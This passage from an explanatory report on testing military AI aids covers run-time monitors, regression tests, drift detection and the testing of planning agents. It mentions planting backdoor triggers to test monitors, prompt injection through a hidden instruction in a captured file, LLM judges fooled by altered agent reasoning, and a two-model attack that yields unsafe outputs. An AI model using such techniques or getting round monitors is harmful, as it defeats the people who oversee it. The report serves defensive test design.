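Suppose the brigade's 10,000 objects a day appear in 1,000 images, and 20 of these images lie outside the operating range. A monitor that catches 90% of the 20 and falsely flags 5% of the other 980 raises 18 + 49 = 67 alarms. Only about one in four of these alarms is correct, and the monitor misses two of the out-of-range images. The same base-rate effect lowers the aid's precision on rare vehicles.

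Testers can move the monitor's limit, as they can move the aid's threshold. The table compares three invented settings. The last column assumes that an analyst searches every flagged image by eye at 43 seconds each, the pace given earlier (a quarter of the day's images in three hours).

| Setting | Bad images caught | Good images flagged | Total alarms | Bad images missed | Time to search by eye |
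|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 14 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 24 | 6 | 17 minutes |
| Middle | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 67 | 2 | 48 minutes |
| Strict | 19 of 20 | 147 of 980 | 166 | 1 | 2 hours |

The strict setting catches one more bad image than the middle one but takes more than an hour longer. Even the middle setting takes slightly more than the analyst's three hours. On a day with 300 alerts, checking them takes 150 minutes. Searching the 67 flagged images adds 48 minutes but removes about 20 alerts from the list, which saves 10 minutes. The total is 188 minutes.

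An average of 20 bad images a day can also hide large differences between days, because haze affects many images at once. The month's 600 bad images might all arrive on one day. The monitor would then flag 540 of them, along with 20 of the day's 400 good images. Searching these 560 by eye would take almost seven hours, so a fallback that works on ordinary days can fail when the brigade needs it most. The brigade should decide beforehand which images the analyst will search first on such a day, and should tell the commander that nobody has searched the rest.

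Testers should also be cautious about the 90% catch rate. If it means the monitor caught 18 of 20 images, the confidence bound used earlier for recall supports a rate of only about 72%. Catching 180 of 200 would support about 86%. Either figure applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test. A monitor that detects haze may not detect snow, so testers should report a separate rate for each kind.

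### Testing the monitor, the switch and the fallback

Adding a monitor creates a larger system that can fail in new ways. The guidebook lists what testers then have to verify, and the right-hand column gives suggested tests for the vehicle aid.

| What testers verify | Test for the vehicle aid |
|---|---|
| The monitor can tell in real time when the model is dependable and when it is not | Feed it known good and bad images at the speed of a real flight |
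| The switch to the fallback, and back again, is timely, effective and reliable | Fly in and out of haze, and measure how long the analyst goes without either method |
| The fallback does the job adequately in the cases that reach it | Measure how many vehicles analysts find by eye in hazy images, not in clear ones |
| The parts do not produce harmful behaviour together | Run the whole system in changing weather and look for rapid switching |
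| A human fallback does not suffer from problems of attention, fatigue, response time or bias | Hand over to the analyst late in a shift, without warning |
| The system works with the power and cooling available | Run all the checks on the ground station's own computer on a hot day |

The third test is easy to get wrong because analysts may find nine out of ten vehicles by eye in clear images, but the monitor sends them the hazy ones, where people also find fewer vehicles.

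The parts of a system can interact harmfully even if each one works as designed. In patchy haze, the monitor might switch the aid off and on every few seconds, and an analyst who sees an empty screen might conclude there are no vehicles. The developer could have the monitor wait for 20 clear images in a row before it turns the aid back on. The screen should also show whether the aid found no vehicles or is switched off.

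Testers can check a monitor by making the model fail on purpose. The National Academies committee proposes simulating a backdoor attack, in which a hidden trigger causes wrong answers, to see whether the monitor detects the change. The brigade's testers could plant a trigger in a copy of the model and run it with the monitor attached. Passing would show only that the monitor can detect that trigger, and an attacker would probably use a different one.

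The guidebook warns that run-time assurance makes it harder to diagnose poor performance and to verify a system's worst behaviour. If a tank is missing from the commander's report, the model, the monitor, the switch or the analyst may have caused the omission. Testers should therefore tell developers early how much a planned monitor will add to the cost and length of testing.

### How well monitors work

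The public evidence gives little reason to assume that monitors have a high catch rate. The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that AI models cannot robustly detect data unlike those in their training, and called detecting gradual shifts a major challenge. This expert judgement is now three years old. The guidebook's 2025 discussion of run-time assurance gives no catch rate for any monitor either.

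Two experiments described earlier tried simple forms of monitoring. Lehmann and colleagues found that setting aside a model's least confident answers stopped helping as image quality fell. Ngu and colleagues' output checks did better, but they could only remove false detections and could not add detections the model had missed.

Comparing images can fail too. When Ramos and colleagues searched for leaked images, they missed most of the copies they had altered, which suggests that the distance between two lists of numbers may differ greatly from a person's judgment of similarity.

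None of these experiments followed a monitor in service. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, studied the monitoring of deployed AI systems through three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* reports that organisations struggle to detect gradual losses of performance and that monitoring tools lack widely accepted standards. A programme should therefore measure its monitor's catch rate on its own images rather than accept a supplier's figure from other data.

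### Regression tests after an update

A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. NASA's software handbook applies this to security features, such as encryption, as well as ordinary functions. In conventional software, engineers can often see which functions a change affects. But retraining can adjust all of a model's parameters at once, so an update meant to improve results in snow can worsen them in other conditions.

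Suppose the developer adds snow images and delivers version 3 of the vehicle aid. On the same 500 vehicles, version 2 marked 460 and version 3 marked 465. The net gain of five comes from 30 vehicles that only version 3 marked, minus 25 that only version 2 marked. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to version 3 about 30% of the time.

Nine of the 25 newly missed vehicles were beside buildings. Version 2 marked 13 of the 25 vehicles there, and version 3 marks only four. An enemy who parks beside buildings would benefit from this update, even though it improved the overall score. Testers should set a limit for each important group before the new version arrives, and reject the version if it breaks any of them. They also have to reset the monitor, because version 3 turns images into different lists of numbers, so the old distance limit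 no longer corresponds to 5% false alarms.

Testers also need new images for each round, because data withheld from training lose value with use. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation by the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), warns that programmes will almost certainly split their data wrongly between training and testing the first time, and advises them to save data for future use.

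The brigade can also run version 3 in the background for two weeks while analysts still see only version 2's alerts. This adapts an idea from Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report by a US defence research institute. They recommend first fielding a system's least risky capability under supervision and having the system record what it would have done with riskier ones. A background run tests version 3 on real images at little cost, but it cannot show how analysts will react to its alerts.

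Computers can repeat tests of the model in minutes, and the Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to automate regression testing as far as possible. Testing the analysts takes longer. One three-hour shift for each of the 20 analysts uses 60 hours of their time, or 720 hours a year if the developer updates the aid every month. The brigade could reserve these trials for updates that noticeably change what analysts see.

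To speed up this work, the Pentagon was looking in March 2026 for a standard test system that could assess new models continuously as developers release them, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. In its announcement, the department asks for comparisons of people alone, AI alone and both together, and for tests under simulated network failures. The announcement describes what the department wants to buy, so it is not evidence that such a system works.

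Pressure to adopt models quickly could leave less time for testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, discuss plans to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. They also discuss a board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. A month is enough to run automated tests, but probably not to recruit analysts, run full shifts and study the errors.

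### Version records and returning to an earlier version

If an analyst reports in March that the aid missed a tank in January, investigators need to know which version was running then. The manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often the developer trains the models, and to track changes across versions of the data and the model. The CDAO presentation recommends connecting test tools to a model registry, a catalogue of versions, so that staff can trace each result to a model.

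For the vehicle aid, each entry should identify the model, training data, camera software, alert threshold and monitor limit. Recording only the model is not enough, because lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 can change the alerts as much as retraining does.

The manual also requires test organisations to support returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if a problem occurs. Testers should practise this before the brigade needs it. They might find that version 2 no longer accepts images from the camera's new software, or that the ground station kept the old model but not its monitor limit. Returning to version 2 also brings back its weaknesses, so if the brigade does this in January, it has to restore the old ban on using the aid over snowy farmland.

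### Changes that require a new operational test

Regression tests check known functions, whereas an operational test checks again whether the whole unit can do its job with the aid. The manual directs programme managers to set criteria that trigger further operational tests after fielding. It also requires a plan for noticing changes to the design or environment, such as new sensors, data feeds and threats, but sets no thresholds. The criteria for the vehicle aid might look like this.

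| What changes | Regression tests are probably enough | A new operational test is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer retrains it on more images of the same kind, and every group stays within its limits | It learns a new type of target, or analysts receive noticeably different alerts |
| Sensor | An identical camera replaces a broken one | A new lens or new camera software changes the images |
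| Data feed | A new server delivers the same files | The aid starts to receive images from another country's drones |
| Mission | The brigade flies over similar ground nearby | The commander wants to use the alerts to aim artillery |
| Threat | The enemy brings more vehicles of a known type | The enemy starts to use decoys or to park beside buildings |

The National Academies committee warns that even a change of camera software can shift the data a model receives. The mission and the threat can also change while the software stays the same, so technical staff may not notice. The brigade's operations and intelligence officers therefore need to know the criteria too.

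Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose the rule allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last. Ten versions that each lose half a point would all pass, yet together they would lose five points. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the last operational test.

Programme managers have a reason to choose loose criteria for when a system needs a new operational test, because testing takes money and time. Testers should agree the criteria with them before fielding. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) can add outside pressure for programmes on its oversight list. DOT&E says programmes stay on the list if they plan substantive changes to their capabilities or if the threat changes.

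The table assumes that somebody decides to install each new version. Agents that change through what they store in memory do not fit this assumption, and the next section discusses them.

### Detecting drift

An unchanged model can perform worse when conditions change, which is called drift. Drift takes two main forms. The inputs may change, for instance when snow falls or dirt gathers on the lens, or the right answer for the same input may change. For example, if the enemy starts to carry troops in civilian lorries, a lorry that looks the same as before may now be a military target.

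Staff can often detect a change in the inputs without knowing the correct answers. They can compare this week's image brightness, distances to the training images and number of alerts with those from the original test. But these comparisons do not show whether the aid has become worse, which staff can learn only by checking its answers against the correct ones. The aid may work well on darker images yet fail to recognise a repainted tank in images that otherwise look normal.

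That comparison requires more cases than people may expect. Suppose the aid is right about 95% of cases of a certain kind, such as military vehicles on open ground, and the brigade wants to notice a fall to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of labelled cases it needs is roughly

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²,

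where p₀ is the old accuracy, p₁ is the new one, and the constants correspond to the two chosen risks. With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.90, n is about 150. To notice a fall to 93%, the brigade would need about 820.

With 150 cases, the brigade expects seven or eight errors if nothing has changed, and it could raise the alarm at 13 errors. The risk of a false alarm is then just under 4%, and the chance of detecting the fall is about 75%. Errors come in whole numbers, so no limit meets both targets exactly.

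Collecting 150 cases can take months. Suppose the analyst spends 18 minutes a day searching 25 randomly chosen images by eye. With 100 military vehicles in 1,000 images, each day's 25 will contain two or three vehicles, so the search takes about 60 days. The brigade cannot save this time by checking only the aid's alerts, because although they can show whether precision has fallen, they include none of the vehicles the aid missed.

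Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the brigade ran independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A reasonable response to a first alarm is to collect a second sample quickly and restrict the aid to less risky uses in the meantime. The guidebook recommends that testers and users set the performance levels that will trigger an intervention. Otherwise, staff who notice a decline may spend weeks debating whether it is serious.

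### Finding the truth when nobody confirms the target

In war, a unit may never learn what it saw or hit. Suppose the brigade reported 200 of the aid's alerts in a month. Patrols and closer drone flights confirmed 80 as military vehicles and 20 as something else, and nobody confirmed the other 100. Leaving out the unconfirmed alerts gives a precision of 80%, but the true figure could be from 40%, if none of the 100 was military, to 90%, if all were.

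The confirmed cases may be unusual, because drones may have looked more closely at vehicles in the open, where the aid works best. To narrow the range, the brigade can choose 20 of the unconfirmed cases at random and make a special effort to identify them. If 12 prove to be military, the best estimate for all 200 alerts is (80 + 60) / 200 = 70%.

Some apparent confirmations only repeat the aid's answer. After an attack, a pilot may report "vehicle destroyed" because the target was listed as a vehicle, when the wreck was a tractor. If staff enter the report as the true answer, they will overestimate the aid's accuracy, and if the developer retrains the model on such reports, it will learn to repeat its mistakes. Staff should therefore record with each label how someone established the truth and whether that person knew the aid's answer. They can also leave a case open, because ground troops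 may reach the site weeks later.

Other methods need no confirmation from the battlefield. For example, the brigade can fly over its own trucks, whose positions it knows. Five flights over 30 trucks each would supply 150 cases, although the cases would resemble one another and the trucks may not look like the enemy's vehicles.

The guidebook also describes two kinds of test for cases without known answers. Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs change sensibly when inputs change. If the aid marks a parked object on one pass but not on the next, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know what the object is. Differential testing compares similar systems. Suppose two models label 1,000 objects as military or not and disagree about 40. One model is wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them has mislabelled 20 or more objects, or 2% of the total. Metamorphic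 testing can miss a mistake that the aid repeats on every pass, and differential testing misses mistakes that both models share.

Aids that propose courses of action are harder to check, because nobody sees the result of a plan that the commander did not choose. A chosen plan may also succeed by luck. Reviewers can judge the chosen and rejected plans without knowing which came from the aid, but their ratings measure opinion, not results.

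### Logs and incident reports

All these checks depend on records from ordinary use. Porter and colleagues recommend that systems record data about themselves and send it through a secure channel to the people who need it, so that testers can learn from exercises and real missions. For each image, the vehicle aid should log the time, version, scores, monitor's result and analyst's decision, with room to add the true answer later. It should also keep a random sample of images without alerts, since those contain the missed vehicles. At 2 megabytes each, a day's 1,000 images would take up only about 2 gigabytes.

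The information may be spread across several systems, with the flight data on the drone, the model version in the ground station and the outcome in a patrol report. ExecutiveGov lists fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. Giving each image an ID number that all three systems record would help. Access to the information also depends on the contract. Porter and colleagues found that suppliers' claims of ownership had already kept testers from seeing inside several systems, and they urge testers to secure rights to the data that systems generate. Staff also need to protect the logs, because an enemy could use them to learn what the aid tends to miss.

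Incident reports supplement routine logs by explaining unusual events. The manual requires test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. The brigade should also report near misses. If the aid marks an ambulance as a military vehicle and the analyst rejects the alert, nobody is harmed, but a more tired analyst might accept the same alert next time. Analysts will report such cases only if the form is short and reporting does not count against them.

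If twenty brigades shared their reports, they would see a pattern in a mistake that a single brigade might see once a year and dismiss. But according to ExecutiveGov, organisations have few ways of sharing information about AI incidents. Somebody also has to read the reports. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust through testing and monitoring. KJZZ reports that only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled by February. The department had 378 recorded uses of AI that month. The military services do much of the monitoring themselves, but three people can do little to connect the services' findings.

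### Expiry dates for evidence

A test result can remain on file long after the conditions it was obtained under have changed. A programme can therefore give each result an expiry date and list events that would end its validity sooner. The vehicle aid's result from June might expire after four months, at the first snowfall or after any change to the model, whichever comes first.

The date should depend on how fast performance declines and how much margin the aid has. If the brigade requires 90% recall, a larger test supports 92%, and earlier versions lost about half a percentage point a month in service, the margin would last about four months. If no earlier version exists, testers can start with a short period and lengthen it if the second test gives much the same result as the first.

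Switching the aid off when the result expires could take away a useful tool in the middle of an operation, since even a somewhat worse aid might find more vehicles than an analyst searching by eye. Expiry can instead change the status of the result from "supported" to "out of date", so that the commander knows the 92% no longer applies and can limit the aid to choosing where to look next.

But a date offers little protection if officials can extend it at will. The programme office may always be too busy to run the next test, and each extension makes the next easier to grant. An extension should require approval from someone outside the programme, a written reason and a date for the new flights.

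## Language models and agents as decision aids

A language model is a learned model that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The vehicle aid can only mark an object and give it a score, but a language model can summarise reports, answer questions or draft a plan. Its answer to the same question may change from one run to the next. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it work through a task in many steps, choose its sources, call other programs (its tools) and store notes for later (its memory).

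The procedure described so far assumes that an aid has one task and that its model stays the same between updates. A language model has many tasks, and an agent may have many tasks as well as a model that changes between updates.

### The gap in the rules

The main American rules for operational testing of AI do not cover language models or agents. The Department of Defense manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI, which includes language models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use in training language models. The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for these techniques mature.

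An excluded programme must still undergo operational testing, in which trained operators try the aid in realistic conditions, because DOT&E explains that the general instruction of the same date covers every system the Pentagon buys through its acquisition system. The programme is exempt only from the manual's specific procedure for AI, including the independent test set that developers may not see. In July 2026 DOT&E's policy page still listed the 2024 manuals and no supplement for generative AI, although restricted guidance may exist.

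Other Pentagon documents fill parts of the gap. Two days after the manual took effect, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) released assessments and tools for leaders of generative AI projects, which it describes in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). (The office is now the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.) The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals more directly with the difficulties of agents. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often untestable, that nobody knows how opaque components will perform in untested scenarios, and that measures for teams of people and machines are immature. But the guidebook is for developmental testing, and programmes are not required to follow it.

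The newest rules cover particular uses or contracts. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Purchasing guidance from October, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, lets officials demand documents about a language model's training and evaluation. It also requires suppliers to answer within 15 business days when the department objects to an output. Testers could use those documents, but the guidance sets no operational test.

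More guidance may follow. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for standard testing methods, although an opinion article in War on the Rocks points out that it assigned no office or money to assurance. In webinar slides, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, invited testers to help with a second version of the AI guidebook. Until new guidance appears, testers have to work out for themselves how much of the existing procedure applies.

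### Which steps still work

Suppose a brigade gives a language model its 200 latest maintenance reports and asks which trucks cannot move tomorrow. The right answer is 12 trucks, but the model lists 11 of them and one that no report mentions. Testers have to decide before the test whether such an answer passes. They might rule that an answer fails if it omits a truck or invents one.

With such a rule, the earlier statistics apply. If testers draw 300 real staff questions at random and the model answers 285 correctly, the test supports a success rate of at least about 92%. Testers should also ask some questions several times and in different words, because the model may give one sergeant the right list and another a wrong one.

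An agent requires more changes, as the table shows.

| Step | Language model answering from fixed documents | Agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|
| State claims | Works, with a scoring rule for free text | The claims must also cover the steps, since an acceptable answer can follow a forbidden action |
| Trace the data | Testers control the documents, but the supplier may not disclose the training data | The agent selects some sources during the run, so logs must record them |
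| Set an operating range | Possible for kinds of document and question, though nobody can list every wording | Depends on whether software limits the tools, sources and memory |
| Measure predictability | Works with repeated and reworded questions | Each trial is a whole run from a recorded starting memory |
| Test with operators | Works, and matters more because wrong answers can be fluent | Works, but the agent that operators learned to use may change |
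| Check in service | Works if the supplier keeps the version fixed | Memory can change the agent's behaviour without a new version |

Data leakage is a particular concern for general models because their training data may contain published test questions and answers. The brigade can reduce the risk by writing questions about maintenance reports that have never left its network.

### A review of 240 testing practices

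*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public analysis of the right-hand column. Command and control means directing forces in a mission, including planning and coordination. The researchers screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if its source explained what testers examine, at what stage and against which criterion. They then identified each practice's assumptions about the system under test, and conducted about a dozen interviews with specialists they knew.

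The methods rest on eight assumptions, and the researchers conclude that agents weaken all of them. In an assurance case, this weakens the warrant, the link between the evidence and the claim. Even if testers state a clear claim and run a sound test, the result may no longer be a good reason to believe the claim about the agent in service.

In one of the paper's five scenarios, a commander gives a planning agent the objective of a campaign, and the agent proposes courses of action over a long planning cycle. It keeps its planning history, so earlier options influence later ones. When the enemy moves or the weather changes, it revises its priorities without waiting for an order. It also delegates the planning of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents, then combines their results.

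Suppose the objective is to secure a port within ten days. The table's last column applies the eight assumptions to this invented campaign and borrows some examples from the paper's other scenarios.

| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption | In the port campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many | The agent constructs new actions from its goal | Moving a repair unit and removing the unit that screens the main attack are both "reassignments" |
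| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses sources as it runs | It reads a captured file that contains a hidden instruction |
| The connected systems are known before deployment | Staff can add tools or agents later | A new weather service joins in the second week |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory persists | Two headquarters with the same inputs receive different plans |
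| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour in unchanged software | The agent stores a guess about enemy fuel and later treats it as an observation |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities | It turns from the port to an airfield, and the plan does not show whether it misread the order |
| Tests of the parts indicate how the whole will behave | Agents pass each other text that nobody specified beforehand | Three sound partial plans contradict one another |
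| A person can supervise the system | Its speed, opacity and changes leave less time to understand it | Staff have ten minutes to review 40 revisions |

The hidden instruction in the second row is an example of prompt injection, an attack that works because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. Checking a file's format will not reveal the attack, because a file containing the hidden instruction can still be correctly formatted.

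The review does not measure how much these weaknesses lower the value of a test. Richard and colleagues inferred them from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent. They also caution that classified programmes may have solved problems that remain open in public documents. A programme can therefore use the eight assumptions as a checklist, but not to estimate how wrong its own test result is.

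### Following the planning agent through a test

The seventh assumption is the easiest to see in the port campaign. The supply agent sends fuel trucks over a bridge on day 4. The strike agent proposes destroying the same bridge on day 3 to cut off the enemy. The intelligence agent has its drones watching the airfield until day 5, so nobody would see the result. A specialist could approve each part, and testing each agent separately would reveal no fault. In a human staff, the supply officer would probably have objected when the two departments met. Richard and colleagues note that when an agent takes over this coordination, the checks that came with it disappear.

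Testers need to examine the combined plan. Ordinary software can check that no unit is in two places at once, that all parts use the same dates and that no convoy crosses a bridge after the bridge is due to be destroyed. It is harder to assess whether the plan is wise. Experienced officers could judge that without knowing who or what wrote it.

An agent can produce different plans for the same problem without being wrong, since a commander may have several good ways to take a port. Richard and colleagues argue that testers should measure how widely the plans vary and how long the agent takes to produce them. Testers could run the agent 50 times with the same orders, tools and starting memory. If 48 of the combined plans pass every check, that supports a pass rate of at least about 88%, but only for an agent with that starting memory.

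After two weeks of planning, the agent has accumulated notes. Testers copy its memory, run the same 50 trials again and find 43 acceptable plans. If the notes made no difference, a drop at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time, so testers need more runs before concluding that the notes caused it. They can then delete groups of notes and repeat the trials to find which ones affect the results. This requires the programme to be able to copy and restore the agent's memory, so the contract should require that feature.

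### How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent that is reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a whole task. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n steps all succeed is

P = pⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without an error about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). For a 50-step task, the figure is about 36%. To complete 20 steps correctly in 90% of runs, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

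Testers would need about 570 trials without a failure for each kind of step to support that rate with separate tests. They can instead run the whole task. If the agent completes 29 independent runs without a failure, the result supports a success rate of at least 90% for the task, regardless of how the steps are related.

An agent's steps are seldom independent, so the accuracy of each step is not enough to determine how often a whole run is free of errors. If a task has 20 steps and each is right in 98% of runs, the share of runs without an error can be anywhere from 60%, if no run contains more than one error, to 98%, if the errors all occur in the same 2% of runs.

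Errors often cluster because some missions are harder than others. Suppose four missions in five are easy, with 99.5% of steps right, and the fifth is hard, with 92% right. The average is still 98%, but now

0.8 × 0.995²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.76,

so about 76% of runs contain no error. This looks better than 67%, but it conceals a success rate of about 90% on easy missions and only 19% on hard ones. Testers should report the two kinds separately.

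Dependence between steps can also make a run worse than the single-step tests suggest. Testers usually give the agent correct information at the start of each of those tests, but in a real run it works from its own earlier outputs and has more text to keep track of as the run continues. If its success rate falls by 0.2 percentage points per step, from 98% at the first to 94.2% at the twentieth, about 45% of runs will be free of errors.

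A mistake can also gain credibility as agents pass it on. The intelligence agent might write that a bridge "may" carry tanks. If the supply agent's summary drops the "may", the guess could appear in the final plan as a fact. Research cited by Richard and colleagues suggests that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

Correcting errors along the way helps considerably. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. A check after each step catches a share c of the errors, and the agent then retries the step once with the same chance of success. The chance that a step ends up right is then 0.98 + 0.02 × c × 0.98.

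| Share of errors the check catches | Runs with all 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

The table assumes that the check never rejects a correct step and that a second attempt is as good as the first. Either assumption may be wrong. An agent that misread a map may misread it again, and a second copy of the same model may approve the mistake because it misreads the map too. A program that compares dates does not have this weakness, but it catches only wrong dates.

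Testers can measure the catch rate by planting errors. They might alter the bridge's capacity in 100 messages between agents and count how many of the wrong figures reach the final plan. If 35 do, the checks stopped 65%. As in the trials with analysts, planted errors should resemble the system's real ones.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "the planning agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims, which testers might be able to support as methods mature.

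| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded role and context | Scenarios sampled from a written description of its mission | Enemies change the conditions on purpose |
| Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid path behind a good answer | Review of each step and tool call | Labelling steps is expensive, and automatic judges make mistakes |
| Software checks important actions before they take effect | Written rules that block forbidden tool calls | A general order is too vague to become a rule |
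| Testers can distinguish a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs and continuous monitoring | A good average can hide instability in some tasks |
| Testers can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs and altered memories | Logs show which notes the agent used, but not which one caused the change |
| Corrections reach every place that holds the wrong information in time | Tests that withdraw a fact and look for remaining copies | The agent may act before the correction arrives |
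| Testers can measure how far the assembly departs from its parts' results | Tests of the whole with different models and connections | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Testers can observe what agents pass to one another | Altered messages and structured handover forms | Agents often exchange free text |
| Testers can find where a failure began and how it spread | Planted errors at each handover | Checks may accept a plausible but false statement |
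| Testers can detect new behaviour in the assembly | Monitoring and attacks on the whole system | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The third claim is probably the most useful for a programme today. Ordinary software placed between the model's output and the tool can enforce a rule such as "never query a source outside this list", however the model arrived at the query. Engineers can test that software by conventional methods, but no such software can enforce an instruction such as "propose a sensible plan".

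The second claim matters because an agent can reach a good plan through faulty steps, such as guessing a fuel figure that happens to be right. Reading every step of 50 runs takes people a long time, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every kind of task. Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning changed the judges' verdicts. In another experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testers can use a judge to choose which runs people read first, but they should have people score a random sample of runs before reporting any of the judge's results.

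Some experimental evidence supports testing the whole system. Richard and colleagues describe a study in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker built that combination, so the figure does not predict how a planning system would behave, but it does show that two models can be much less safe together than separately. The software around a model can also affect performance about as much as the choice of model, so a supplier's score for the model alone may be a poor guide to the agent's performance.

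According to a study that Richard and colleagues cite, the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs. A programme should therefore measure how much results vary between runs of the same setup before it compares two ways of connecting its agents.

None of the ten claims establishes that a person can supervise the agent, which Richard and colleagues call the largest remaining gap. They leave this out because it requires experiments with people, which their collection of methods did not include. They also argue that testers first need a stable estimate of the agent's performance, since nobody can judge whether an officer trusts the agent too much without knowing how good it is. Testers could start with the trials with analysts described earlier, for instance by planting wrong plans and counting how many the staff reject,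 but they would have to repeat the trials as the agent's memory grows.

### Agents in use and the tests behind them

The United States is already introducing agents of this kind. In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues quote its promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". No one can check that promise until the programme states which claims it will test and what result would count as failure.

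General models have spread quickly through the rest of the department. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July. One tester spending a day on each agent would need more than 450 working years. Many of the agents may do harmless office work, so the department would first need to find those that influence operations.

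Language models are also used in targeting. In the war against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to War on the Rocks. That figure does not show how many of the targets were correct.

The department has begun to look for better test tools. The March 2026 request mentioned earlier, Mystic Depot, is for two products, according to ExecutiveGov. One is an evaluation harness (software that connects to any supplier's model, runs tests and records the results). It must handle agents, attacks and tests with people. The other is a method for building benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scoring rules) for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Suppliers must show how they would break a mission into measurable tasks, set fair baselines with openly available models and make the benchmarks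 hard to game.

War on the Rocks argues that the department relies on benchmarks from the companies whose models it is buying. A benchmark that the government owns and keeps secret would address this weakness, much as the independent test set did for the vehicle aid. It would also let testers compare a new version with the old one in days, which matters because suppliers release models every few months and the department wants to adopt them within 30 days. But a benchmark measures performance only on the tasks its makers chose. Agent Network would select its own sources in a changing situation, so it would also need tests in which the information changes and some of it is false.

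One published test of language models for military work was a red-teaming exercise in healthcare, in which people deliberately looked for failures. They found more than 800 potential issues, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*. These findings are useful for repairs, but their number is not an error rate because it depends on how many people looked and for how long.

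War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a civilian benchmark of factual reliability. Leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of its short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. A model that answers from the brigade's maintenance reports may do much better. The wide spread in results is a reason to test each model on the unit's own questions.

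Other military figures are easy to misapply. War on the Rocks also reports that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those results concern object recognition and don't measure how well a language model plans. The DASH planning results described earlier are also of limited use because they don't show how crews performed with the tools.

Units could supply some of the missing evidence. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) describes a 180-day pilot that places technical experts in operational units. These experts will see failures that no benchmark includes, and could record them along with the number of tasks attempted. Their presence will also make the results look better than those of a unit working without them.

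### The dispute over a general model's operating range

Some of the evidence above suggests that a general model cannot have a meaningful operating range. The vehicle aid's range consisted of factors such as height and haze, which testers could list and vary. No comparable list exists of all the orders and reports that a planning agent might read. Two requests that look alike to a tester can lead the agent to take different steps, and its memory and tools may change soon after the test.

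Developers of self-driving cars describe the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, then sample test scenarios from that description. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this method to command and control, but point out that the conditions of a military operation are much harder to specify in advance than a car's because an enemy contests them. For example, a captured document with a hidden instruction may fit every written limit and still make the agent fail.

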